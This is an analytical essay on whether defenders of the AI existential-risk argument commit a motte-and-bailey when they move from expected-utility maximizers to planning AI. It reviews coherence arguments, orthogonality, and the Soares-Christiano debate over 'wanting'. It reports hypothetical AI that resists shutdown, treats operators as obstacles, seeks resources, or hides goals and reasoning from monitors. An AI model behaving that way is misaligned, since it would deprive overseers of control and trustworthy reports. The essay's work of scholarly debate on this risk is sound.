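# Motte-and-Bailey Charges Against the Planning Version of the AI Risk Argument

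## The maximizer argument, its weaker successor, and what the charge claims

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity usually include a claim about how such systems would make decisions. An older version of that claim came from decision theory, the formal study of choice. It held that a sufficiently advanced AI would act as an expected utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Many people who still expect catastrophe now start from the weaker claim that capable AI makes plans and carries them out.

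Some critics say that proponents of the planning version use a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged while otherwise relying on a bolder claim that the defence does not support. The bolder claims here, called the "strong predictions", are that advanced AI would acquire resources relentlessly and that it would keep no stable compromise with humans.

### The older argument

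Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces expected utility with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weight each payoff by its chance and the bet has an expected value of £3 (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4). Expected utility theory extends the method to any decision. It replaces money with utility, a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome, and it replaces objective chances with the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act *a*,

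EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in a state, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An AI need not calculate any of this to count as a maximizer. It only has to behave as if it did.

The traditional reason for expecting an AI to behave that way is a coherence argument. Decision theorists have proved that an agent will act as an expected utility maximizer if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Independence requires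 that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third prospect to a gamble between B and that same prospect at the same odds.

The argument for obeying the axioms is that violating them costs money. Suppose someone prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. If they start with an apple and pay a penny for each swap, they will end up with the same apple and three pennies fewer. Philosophers call this a money pump. According to Bales, the use of this reasoning to predict AI behaviour began with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it.

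1. An agent that does not fit the expected utility model will sometimes choose options that are worse by its own lights. Advanced AI will not make mistakes of that kind.
2. So advanced AI will behave as an expected utility maximizer over outcomes in the world. (This is the maximizer premise.)
3. Maximizers with very different final goals share useful subgoals, such as getting resources, surviving and keeping their goals unchanged. (This is instrumental convergence.)
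4. Humans hold resources that the AI could use, and they might switch it off. Unless its goal closely matches what humans care about, its interests and theirs conflict.
5. The AI is more capable, so it wins the conflict, and humans permanently lose control of their future or die.

Few people ever relied on the first step alone. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) sets out the standard case for existential risk and lists coherence arguments as just one reason to expect AI systems with goals, alongside the economic value of goal-directed behaviour and the chance that training produces it unintentionally. A later step also has a gap, since a subgoal can be useful without being worth pursuing to the point of disempowering humanity, a distinction that the philosopher David Thorstad has pressed. But the coherence step was especially attractive because it seemed to yield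 a prediction about minds nobody had built yet while assuming almost nothing about how they would be built.

### Two objections to the coherence step

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) grants that a superintelligent agent would look to us like an expected utility maximizer, but he objects that everything else also looks like one.

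Every agent maximizes some utility function. An agent's policy is the complete rule for what it does after every possible history of events. The agent perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 point whenever it takes the action its policy prescribes and 0 for any other action. Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. The robot has no goals in any ordinary sense and no preferences that a trader could exploit, but it still maximizes expected utility for the function that rewards exactly those twitches. Learning that a future AI will maximize *some* utility function therefore does not rule out any behavior.

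One could object that the twitching robot is not intelligent, but Shah answers that in principle it could be, because it might contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on what it does. A better objection is that nobody would build such a robot. Shah wholeheartedly agrees, but points out that this objection relies on facts about the people building AI, which are not part of any theorem about rational choice.

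The step about conflict has the same problem. People who worried about maximizers often added that a slightly wrong utility function would be enough for disaster. Shah imagines a function that scores whole histories of the universe as 1 or 0 and mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. Small errors become catastrophic when the function encodes a goal and gets something important in that goal wrong, and a system can be coherent without having goals. Shah also notes that Omohundro's 2008 paper never derived goals. It defined an AI as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world" and reasoned from there to utility maximization. The 2008 argument therefore already rested on something close to the weaker premise, which complicates the claim that defenders invented that premise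 later as a refuge.

The twitching robot example works only if utility is allowed to depend on complete histories, including the agent's own actions. If utility may depend only on the state of the world at a given time, the axioms exclude some behaviour. Shah concedes that this restriction makes the theory more interesting, but sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would take that form.

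Bales reaches the same verdict on triviality and says that a repair would require an argument for limits on which utility functions advanced AI will have. One candidate is a function that gives 1 unit for every chess game won, at any time and place, with no ceiling on the number of games. A system with that function would have continuing uses for resources and for its own survival. Those uses come from the open-ended goal, and the expected utility formula adds little, since a maximizer with the goal of winning one game on Tuesday would satisfy the same axioms. The maximizer premise therefore supports the strong predictions only when combined with a claim about the kind of goals the AI will have, and evidence for that claim has to come from elsewhere, such as the way developers train current systems.

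The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more basic objection in 2023. Writers on AI risk had often cited "coherence theorems" to claim that any agent outside the expected utility model is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent fits the expected utility model if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms, but their result does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the coherence argument was meant to establish. Dutch book arguments, which involve sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an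 agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

Completeness is the axiom most open to challenge. Suppose a collector has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her family's long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Her preferences instead have a gap, and no utility function can represent them. It would have to give the album the same value as the egg alone and the same value as the egg with a dollar, even though she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

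Suppose a trader offers her the album for the egg and the dollar. She accepts, since she has no preference against the trade. He then offers her the egg alone for the album. If she accepts again, she has the egg back but has lost a dollar. She can avoid this by never taking anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. She gave up the egg with the dollar, and she likes the egg alone less than that, so she refuses the second trade and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she has none between the egg and the album. The money pump therefore fails, even though she is still not an expected utility maximizer.

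After her refusal, the collector behaves just like someone who ranks the album above the egg, so a defender can reply that each trade closes one of the gaps in her preferences and that enough trades would close them all. In a note, Bales suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds when the aim is to predict an AI's behaviour, though he does not defend this at length. He still rejects the coherence argument, because nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent who will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some awful outcome, however small the risk. That may be odd behaviour, but the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss. Bales also doubts that anyone would find it worth the effort to make an AI immune to every possible money pump.

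Neither objection shows that advanced AI is safe. Thornley has said that agents outside the expected utility model can still be dangerous, and Shah expected a system that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-driven most of the time. But if the objections are right, high intelligence alone is not enough to infer that an AI will be a maximizer. Anyone making the strong predictions first has to say what AI systems will be like and why.

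### The planning premise

The successor to the maximizer premise is that capable AI will choose actions because of their expected consequences, and that when an obstacle blocks one route to an outcome, it will look for another.

Nate Soares, a prominent defender of the view that advanced AI threatens human extinction, uses "wanting" in a behaviorist sense to describe a system that reliably causes an outcome in this way. Critics have also singled out the idea for examination. The sceptical essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* treats "Consequentialist Planning" as a separate concept and as the foundation of the stories it questions.

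The planning premise rules out some systems, such as a robot that only twitches. An AI travel agent that finds another route after an airline cancels a flight satisfies it. That system plans and works around obstacles, then stops once it has the ticket. The two sentences don't require a system to have one fixed scale of value, to be consistent across every choice, or to have a use for more of anything once its task is over. The two arguments compare as follows.

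| | Maximizer argument | Planning argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise about AI | It always picks the option with the highest expected utility over outcomes in the world | It picks actions for their expected consequences and works around obstacles |
| Main support | Coherence arguments | The usefulness of planning, and what training rewards |
| When the AI stops | When no available option has higher expected utility | Depends on the goal and on what else limits the AI |
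| Rules, habits and its own conduct | Matter only through their effect on outcomes | May limit the plan or override it |
| Route to the strong predictions | Instrumental convergence, given an open-ended goal | In dispute |

### What counts as a motte-and-bailey

The term "motte-and-bailey" comes from Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), which was not about AI. A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound (the motte) and an area of good land around it (the bailey), enclosed by a ditch. People wanted the land and withdrew to the dark, dank tower only when attackers pressed hard, then came out again once the attackers gave up. In Shackel's analogy, the bailey is a philosophical position that its proponents want but can only lightly defend, and the motte is one they can easily defend but do not much care for. He locates the fault in "systematic vacillation" between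 the two. One of his examples is *The Social Construction of Reality*, an exciting title for a book in which Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann remark early on that they of course mean the construction of beliefs. The blog post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) later helped popularize the phrase, which is now a common and often loose accusation in online argument.

In the accusation against defenders of the AI risk argument, the planning premise is the motte, and the strong predictions, along with the maximizer premise that once supported them, are the bailey. Shackel describes the fallacy but doesn't list criteria for identifying it. The accusation holds here only if four things are true.

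1. The same person, or a group with a shared position, makes both the modest claim and the bold one.
2. They still rely on the bold claim. It appears in their forecasts or recommendations, or those make no sense without it.
3. The support they offer when challenged covers only the modest claim.
4. They have no further argument that leads from the modest claim to the bold one.

The charge depends on there being no argument that connects the modest claim to the strong one. Every argument moves from premises that people accept to a conclusion that they doubted, and from the outside this can look like retreating to a safe claim and then returning to a bolder one. Somebody who shows how planning leads to relentless acquisition of resources is making legitimate use of the planning premise. Even if the connecting argument is weak, it is not missing, and the right response is to say where it fails,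 because a charge of bad faith only gets in the way.

Weakening a claim is not a fault either, and Bales does it honestly. He says that the premises of the expected utility argument fail, then asks what a more careful version could still show. He weakens the conclusion accordingly, to the claim that exploitability may push AI towards expected utility maximization, perhaps without bringing it very close. Suspicion is reasonable when someone abandons the premise that seemed to produce their confidence in catastrophe but stays just as confident. That doesn't prove the charge, because the confidence may have rested on other reasons from the start, as Grace's list of separate supports suggests.

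A motte-and-bailey charge also depends on who made each claim. Yudkowsky relied on coherence arguments. Shah rejected them as grounds for expecting goals, and treated the idea that humans are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate question. A critic who combines the careful premise from one with the frightening forecast from the other has found only a disagreement between two people. Shackel has since accepted this defence only in part. He describes a motte-and-bailey as a doctrine, meaning a body of claims rather than a single argument, so people who declare their allegiance to the whole doctrine can share the blame when some of them advance the bold parts under cover of others who defend the modest parts. That seems right for the joint authors of a book or an organisation with an official position, but it is much harder to apply to everyone who worries about AI, because they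 have no common doctrine.

### Testing for a switch in meaning

A motte-and-bailey often relies on a word that changes meaning between the defence and the forecast, which philosophers call equivocation. One can test for it by substituting a single meaning wherever the word occurs and checking whether every step still holds. Shackel applied this test to a passage by the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who had defined truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaced the word with that definition throughout, startling claims about truth became ordinary remarks about institutions.

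Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, apply the test to the word "intelligence". They reconstruct the case for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Both premises seem true to them, but on different readings of "intelligence". An AI that escapes human control seems to need general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis seems true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. The argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between the premises, so they try each meaning in both.

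If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis becomes harder to defend. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, including for ethical reasons, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a far more intelligent mind could not do the same.

If intelligence means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, the problem is the claim about control. Programs that play chess and Go far better than any human already exist and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. Omohundro had imagined a chess computer that works out that it would play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply, and perhaps no humans around to interfere. Müller and Cannon reply that the machine must step outside the game and survey its situation to work this out, and they ask why it would stop there. They imagine a vastly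 improved Go program that can work out that it will not win if someone turns it off, but can never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. The line between the two thoughts seems arbitrary to them. They conclude that no single notion of intelligence makes both premises true, but add that they could well be wrong.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, thinks they are. He keeps instrumental intelligence in both premises and argues that it is enough. A superintelligent AI could certainly reflect on its final goal, but to judge whether another goal would be better it needs a standard, and the standard it has is its present goal. An AI built to maximize paperclips, wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead, asks which choice leads to more paperclips. It will nearly always keep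 the goal it has. (Häggström allows exceptions, as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first one changes its goal, and promises a mountain of them if it does.)

He distinguishes being able to consider a proposition from coming to believe it, in response to the claim that the Go program cannot reach certain thoughts. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is false for that program, and the program is intelligent enough to recognize this.

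Häggström admits that his argument could fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover and that compel any agent who knows them to act accordingly. He is sceptical that all of this is true but does not rule it out, and he concedes that, if it is, his appeal to stable final goals is a little circular. He thinks this possibility lowers the risk without removing it, and he estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at close to 10%.

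His reply answers the charge about "intelligence". Both premises now use the word in the same sense, leaving a substantive disagreement about ethics and motivation. But his machines *maximize* paperclips or wins at Go. Reflecting on their goals poses little threat to those goals because they judge any change by a single standard. An AI with several competing concerns, or with none that it holds fixed, could not use one measure to decide whether to change its goals. His defense of "intelligence" therefore depends on "maximize", which the planning premise gave up.

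A test of the newer argument should therefore check what "pursues goals" means at each step. If it means "maximizes expected utility" at every step, and the goal is open-ended, then resource acquisition and conflict with humans follow fairly easily, but the opening claim about AI relies on the coherence arguments that Shah and Thornley attacked. If it means "plans and works around obstacles" at every step, the opening claim is much easier to defend, but the later steps then need more defense, since people first worked them out with a maximizer in mind.

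## What the planning premise says, and the dispute over "wanting"

Yudkowsky set out the planning premise in online conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. Soares gave a shorter version in a 2023 post. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, replied that Soares was relying on a motte-and-bailey.

### Yudkowsky's search over outcomes

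Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could understand the world much better than humans while being much less "agentic", which Ngo roughly defined as having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. Ngo thought it could. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, already handled a range of reasoning tasks without seeming to pursue anything. Yudkowsky replied that he would be very surprised if such problems turned out not to be search problems. In a search, a system generates candidate actions, predicts their outcomes, scores those outcomes and looks for a candidate that scores high. He chose this dry description because his usual terms had confused people.

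Yudkowsky gave the example of food. Humans get food even when they are put in different environments, so something inside them must in effect be searching for movements that end in food. He said that humans contain only "fragments of consequentialism", meaning bits of machinery that choose actions by their results, and that human behaviour works only to the extent that these fragments add up to a rough version of full consequentialism.

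Ngo suggested that following rules might be just as natural for a mind as aiming at results. If developers trained an AI on a lot of data that rewarded obedience, he expected obedience to become a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky asked why, if so, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. A person with a goal can work out what to do in each new situation. A rulebook that got equally good results would need an unmanageable number of "if you observe this, do that" instructions, since its writers would have to anticipate every complication. Ngo agreed, and narrowed the question to whether high-level goals about outcomes are more natural than high-level goals about conduct. On obedience, Yudkowsky objected that strong optimization for one thing tends to produce a mind that pursues things correlated with it instead. For example,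 evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but they have no instinct to maximize it explicitly.

This version of the planning premise assumes that reliably reaching difficult outcomes requires a search over consequences, and that a system trained to do this well in one area will be close to doing it well in others. Yudkowsky illustrated the second assumption by saying that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but has no basic ability to drive blue ones. He did not assume that the system has an explicit utility function or that its choices are perfectly consistent.

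He also conceded that a shallow system that memorized huge numbers of proof patterns might prove theorems beyond human reach without becoming agentic. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics probably would not destroy the world if it had the intelligence of a "village idiot", though he worried more about one at Einstein's level. He said his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that he was mostly concerned with what developers will build first using something like current methods.

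Much of the danger in Yudkowsky's account comes from a separate claim about strategy. He expected that, at best, only a few groups would have human-level AI for three months to two years, after which too many others could build AI that destroys the world. One of the early groups would therefore have to use its AI to prevent this, through what he called a "pivotal act". Ngo proposed several weaker systems, such as one that analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran, and one that loses track of what it is doing after a week because its training never rewarded long memory. Yudkowsky granted that the first might be less dangerous than an AI doing active science and that limits on memory could reduce danger, but he asked what anyone could do with an intelligence weakened in this way. Because this objection is about usefulness, someone could accept everything he said about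 search and still think that many modest systems, or ordinary regulation, would be enough to keep the world safe.

Yudkowsky still used expected utility to teach people why a capable AI would resist correction. He wanted them to try designing an agent that lets its operators press a shutdown button but doesn't try to make them press it, an exercise that requires the expected utility framework. Afterwards, he complained, they decide to build a good optimizer without explicit utilities, as if the formalism had caused the problem. He compared them to someone who thinks an engine can escape the laws of thermodynamics because it looks nothing like the idealized Carnot engine in a physics textbook.

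Yudkowsky uses this comparison to link untidy planners to maximizers, but the link is incomplete. Engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate the highest efficiency that any heat engine could reach between two temperatures, including engines unlike Carnot's. Yudkowsky offered no comparable result about how closely a partial planner must resemble a maximizer, or at what point it would start resisting shutdown. He admitted that he had tried once or twice to write the explanation down, without success.

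Yudkowsky also asked readers not to report any single reply as his main argument, because what he says in a conversation depends heavily on what the other person doubts. An answer aimed at one person's doubt can look to a reader with a different doubt like the retreat that a motte-and-bailey charge alleges.

### Soares's definition of wanting

By 2023 language models could write essays and code but showed few signs of having goals. Some people asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the models' lack of apparent desires and their weakness at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects, were more or less the same fact.

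1. A long task involves steering the real world into a particular outcome that is hard to reach, despite surprises that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wanders off towards a new target whenever it meets an obstacle will not reliably reach the one it started with.
3. So a system that succeeds at long tasks must be able to understand obstacles, get past them and turn back towards the same target.
4. If a system causes an outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, it "wants" that outcome in the behaviorist sense.

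The fourth step is a definition, and Soares says it implies nothing about feelings or inner states. He illustrates it with an example he credits to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might talk about its goals without knowing how it worked inside. Soares says an AI can be partly goal-oriented without being maximally so. The definition doesn't require a utility function or consistency across all the AI's choices, and the outcome the AI wants can be small. Even a chess program qualifies to some extent, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves.

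He then argues, with what he calls "even less argument", that an AI that has learned to pursue targets may not be pursuing the one its developers trained it on. He again uses humans as the example. Evolution selected them for reproductive success, but they came to want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. When they invented birth control, it became clear that they had never been aiming for reproductive success. Soares expects an AI's goals to be a similar mix of things that correlated with success in training.

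Soares ends with a warning that as the AI takes on harder problems and develops new tools, it becomes able to remove obstacles in general, including people who try to shut it down. He advises against building such systems until developers know how to give them the right targets.

The chess program also exposes a gap in the argument. It overcomes every obstacle its opponent puts on the board but does nothing when someone closes the laptop, so its wanting, in Soares's sense, covers only obstacles within the game. An AI travel agent could likewise work relentlessly around cancelled flights and still stop without resistance when its operators withdraw an instruction. Whether an AI treats its operators as obstacles depends on what it is aiming at, and on whether doing what they say is part of that aim, rather than on its skill at removing obstacles. A defender can reply that a system skilled enough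 to handle any obstacle will also be able to handle its operators. That seems right, but having this ability doesn't settle whether the system will use it against them, which is what the warning is about.

### Where a system's capabilities come from

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from what difficult tasks require. In an online discussion about why people focus on expected utility maximizers, one participant instead asked where an AI system gets its capabilities. The person who started the discussion saw AI as an existential threat, but did not expect any AI that matters to be an expected utility maximizer and worried that the focus on them was a distraction or worse.

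The participant wrote that an ordinary program gets its capabilities from the programmer, who imagines the situations it may face and writes rules for them. A language model gets its capabilities by imitating text in which people describe useful things they have done. A system can also gain capabilities through consequentialism, which the participant defined broadly as choosing actions because they have the desired consequences. Imitation might produce an AI that matches the best human at every task, which no single human can do. The participant doubted that imitation could go much further, because a system that only imitates cannot extend its own abilities. An AI far beyond human level would therefore have to rely on consequentialism.

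This supports the planning premise better than the coherence argument did, because it concerns how developers make systems capable and does not depend on a theorem about ideal choice. It also limits the premise. The participant thought AI built purely by imitation might carry risks too, but felt less able to predict them.

In the same answer, the participant then moves from the weaker premise to the stronger one. After defining consequentialism as choosing actions for their consequences, the participant says that utility maximization captures its essence, and concludes that many of the classical arguments for AI risk apply to consequentialist AI far above human level. A travel agent that stops once it has a ticket is a consequentialist by the original definition, but the classical arguments about endless acquisition of resources don't apply to it. Those arguments apply more easily if "consequentialist"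 means "utility maximizer", but the account of where capabilities come from has not shown that very capable AI will be a maximizer. The participant does say that more complicated kinds of consequentialism still draw most of their ability from a core of utility maximization. That would connect the two meanings if true, but the participant gives no argument for it.

This is one person's forum answer, so it is very weak evidence about Yudkowsky, Soares or anyone else who has defended the argument at length. Another participant in the same discussion reported mentally substituting a different concept when other people mention expected utility maximization, if that makes the argument more sensible. A third thought that the emphasis on maximizers persists mainly because nobody has a good formal theory of weaker goal-directed systems, so nobody really knows how to reason about them. This suggests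 an innocent explanation, that people reason about maximizers because the mathematics is available and then apply their conclusions to planners in general without checking that they still follow.

### Christiano's charge

Christiano called Soares's use of "wanting" a "semantic motte and bailey". He pointed out that language models already had the behaviour in Soares's definition. A model that is asked how to achieve X suggests methods, and it suggests ways around obstacles that come up. If it is connected to tools that let it act, it will frequently achieve X despite obstacles. Christiano said that no one disputes this and that it isn't the kind of wanting that arguments about AI risk depend on.

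Those arguments rely on humans being unable to control or test for what the AI wants. If a model wants X only because somebody asked for X, changing the request changes what it wants. Christiano saw two claims joined together.

1. If people use an AI to achieve a long task, then by definition the overall system wanted to achieve it.
2. If an AI wants something, it will undermine the tests and safety measures of the people running it.

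He thought the two claims were persuasive together mostly because the meaning of "want" changed between them. If both use Soares's definition, the first claim is true, but the second is false of a model that pursues whatever its latest instructions say. If "want" instead means having a preference that persists when the operators ask for something else, the second claim is much more plausible, but nothing in Soares's definition supports the first.

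The definition also fits badly with the observation Soares agreed with and set out to explain, that AI did not seem to have many desires. Christiano noted that, by this definition, a language model asked to achieve X already wants X. People who said that language models had turned out not to want things mostly meant that the models had no preferences about their own training or preferences that stayed coherent over time, so showing that models lacked persistence on long tasks does not answer them.

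Christiano's alternative separates finding the actions that lead to an outcome from valuing that outcome. Suppose a company uses an AI to manage the construction of a warehouse. An ordinary program, called a scaffold, prompts a language model for the action that would best advance the project, carries it out, reports the result to the model and prompts it again. When a supplier goes bankrupt, the model suggests another, and when the ground floods, it proposes a new schedule. After six months the warehouse is finished, and the combined system has overcome many obstacles. If the company then asks how to demolish the building, the model may answer just as readily. It was good at working out which actions lead to which results, but it did not value the warehouse itself.

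Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, described a way to train something like this. Suppose developers want an AI to achieve an objective that takes six months. A person reviews its actions an hour at a time and rates how good they look for the long-term objective. The training never rewards the outcome at six months, so the AI is more likely to end up wanting to take actions the reviewer will approve of than wanting that outcome. Greenblatt compared agents built from language models to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run. The manager keeps redirecting the employee, and the firm reaches goals that the employee never thinks about. He acknowledged that hourly ratings would often differ from what is best for the final result and that the loss in performance might be large, but he thought it unclear that the loss had to be prohibitive.

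In Greenblatt's account, agents like this avoid the danger of hidden objectives because humans write the prompts and scaffolds, understand why they work, and can read the model's intermediate goals in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. He added a large exception, which is that this could stop being true if the agents got most of their power from large amounts of reinforcement learning, training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The example shows that the planning premise can be true while the AI has no persistent goal of its own, but it doesn't show that developers will keep building AI this way.

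Christiano also expected more powerful AI systems to be more likely to have wants, but for a reason unrelated to the length of tasks. He thought an AI that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently went along with reward in training. He disagreed with Soares about the evidence, arguing that every new language model provides some information about whether capable systems develop the dangerous kind of wants, and that people who had predicted agents should already have been revising their expectations somewhat. He asked Soares to name a task that AI would be unable to do before it started wanting things, and guessed that he himself would still be making the same argument after AI had made research and development ten times faster.

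### Replies to the charge

One commenter answered Christiano with earlier remarks by Soares, who had argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance. A biologist planning a series of experiments would need a separate branch for every possible result, and each branch would have to include the new ideas that the result might prompt. It would be far more efficient to use a reasoner that can think about the results as they arrive.

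Soares applied this to an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. If asked for a plan to do something hard, the oracle might find no plan or run out of time and memory, which would make it useless. It might produce a plan that involves running a reasoner in real time, which people would then have to make safe. Or it might require a steady supply of observations and recommend one action at a time, without anyone being able to see why. Soares thought that calling this last system an oracle only gives people false comfort.

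The warehouse project is an example of the last case. Greenblatt objected that asking for the best action many times seems no different in kind from asking once. Soares is right that the repeated questions and answers form a system that steers events, and that people should judge the safety of the whole system. But if the scaffold attaches the company's goal to each question, the company chooses what the system steers toward. An AI could still have a hidden goal and recommend actions that serve it, and a person who could not follow its reasons might never notice. Soares explains why such a goal would be hard to detect but gives no reason to expect one.

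Another commenter, trying to put the defenders' case in terms they would accept, focused on the language model and its scaffold as a combined system. Examining the model alone might reveal no worrying goals, but the combined system could still behave like something with goals. Developers have a reason to keep making such systems better at removing obstacles, because that makes them more useful, and more complicated problems require the system to do more without human help. After enough rounds of this, the system might become dangerously powerful, even if no part of it ever had a goal about the world. The commenter did not expect this to happen, and thought there were strong forces against it and many safer alternatives along the way. The argument is still useful because it describes a route from planning to danger that doesn't depend on the language model secretly wanting anything. Anyone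 making it would still have to explain why the combined system ends up with a target that its operators can't change.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, gave the most direct reply to the charge. He agreed that an AI would be very safe if its wants were visible and it wanted whatever its prompt told it to want. But he said this would still count as wanting, and Soares's title had only claimed that wanting goes with success at long tasks, not that the wanting would be hidden or uncontrollable. He proposed first settling whether AI that can do long tasks will want things, and then arguing about whether its wants will be transparent and under human control.

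He worried about the later stage because he doubted that an AI's wants would remain as easy to see and control as they were in 2023 if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning. He was studying what happens once a model's written reasoning is no longer a faithful record, for example when the model uses euphemisms while considering whether its goals differ from those of its developers. Much of his hope for a technical solution depended on keeping that reasoning faithful. Another participant predicted that anyone willing to train a personal agent with reinforcement learning would gain obvious and tempting advantages.

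Christiano replied that, if this was the argument, a better post would show language-model agents achieving goals and point out that more capable agents would become increasingly scary if they wanted something at odds with what humans want. Kokotajlo answered that he already explained the risk to people in almost exactly this way. By that point they disagreed less about AI than about what Soares had meant. Kokotajlo said he was not there to defend Soares's decision to write the post, but he read Soares charitably, as saying that the models of 2023 were not very far along a spectrum of wanting on which humans are much further ahead.

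Staging the argument is legitimate and makes the dispute much clearer, but it also makes what the first stage can establish less valuable. If wanting just means how reliably a system gets past obstacles to a target, then better performance on long tasks brings more wanting almost by definition. Soares said that his point seemed close to a tautology. He cannot also use it as evidence that an AI will resist shutdown, since a tautology is equally true of AI that resists and AI that does not. Greenblatt also thought Kokotajlo's reading was milder than what Soares had written, which was that imagining success at long tasks without more wanting was to imagine "a contradiction" or at least something extremely surprising. Greenblatt thought his own example of a redirected agent directly contradicted this claim, if wanting means what the risk argument needs it to mean. If wanting has the behaviorist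 meaning, the example does not contradict Soares, because the combined system does want the result.

Other commenters tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. One gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded readers judged better than a random novel from a typical American bookstore at least half the time. If that happened, the commenter was 85% confident that it would be possible with AI as "tool-like" as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Judges could settle the first prediction, but nobody had a test for the second. A critic replied that defining "tool-like" was nearly the whole dispute and would take substantial scientific progress, much as people once struggled to say what separates living from non-living things. The commenter asked how anyone could learn from evidence without knowing what it would look like, and suggested that polling AI researchers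 on how much a system seemed to want things would be good enough for a bet. That seems reasonable, since Soares must have had some observable behaviour in mind when he agreed that the models of 2023 did not want much. Describing that behaviour would have made it harder for either side to change the meaning of "wanting" later.

In December 2024 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published a critical review of Soares's post. He accepted its central point. He wrote that people worried about AI are relieved that language models do not try hard to accomplish long-term goals by themselves, while investors who want AI that can found and run a company are disappointed by this and pay people to change it. If those people succeed, the reason for relief disappears. But Byrnes said that nothing in the post proves humanity is doomed, and he didn't think Soares had explicitly claimed otherwise. He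 thought the post seemed to make such an argument and that this had confused commenters.

Byrnes listed three ways to avoid catastrophe that are consistent with Soares's argument or make it irrelevant. An AI could want to accomplish a long-term goal and also want to act with integrity and be helpful, with the second desire prevailing when the two conflict, as it does in some people. Developers might build an AI whose desire for the goal does not extend to betraying them in new situations, although Byrnes was sceptical about doing this in practice. People could also decide to keep humans involved instead of building AI that pursues long-term goals by itself. The first two are compatible with Soares's definition of wanting, and Soares does not discuss either.

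*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a related argument in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It grants that worries about AI with alien drives have force, but argues that safe AI doesn't need long-term aims that humans would be happy to see it pursue with extreme intensity. It expresses the least concern about systems of intermediate ability, which matter most for using AI to help make later AI safe. If that is right, a system might be able to plan well enough to be useful without being the kind of agent Soares warns about.

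### Whether the charge holds against Soares

Soares makes both the modest claim and the bold one. He defines wanting modestly but ends with an AI that treats a human trying to turn it off as one more obstacle. His advice not to build general obstacle-removers also relies on the bold claim, since it would make little sense if operators could redirect them with a new instruction. But his bold claim is narrower than the strong predictions. He describes an AI that won't accept being stopped, which matters for whether a compromise with it could last. He says nothing about it relentlessly acquiring resources.

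It is harder to show that Soares retreats to the modest claim when challenged. Most of his reasoning supports only that claim, but the reply that best fits the motte-and-bailey pattern came from Kokotajlo, who argued that the title never included uncontrollable wanting and said he was not defending the post as a whole. It would be unfair to hold Soares responsible for Kokotajlo's more cautious reading.

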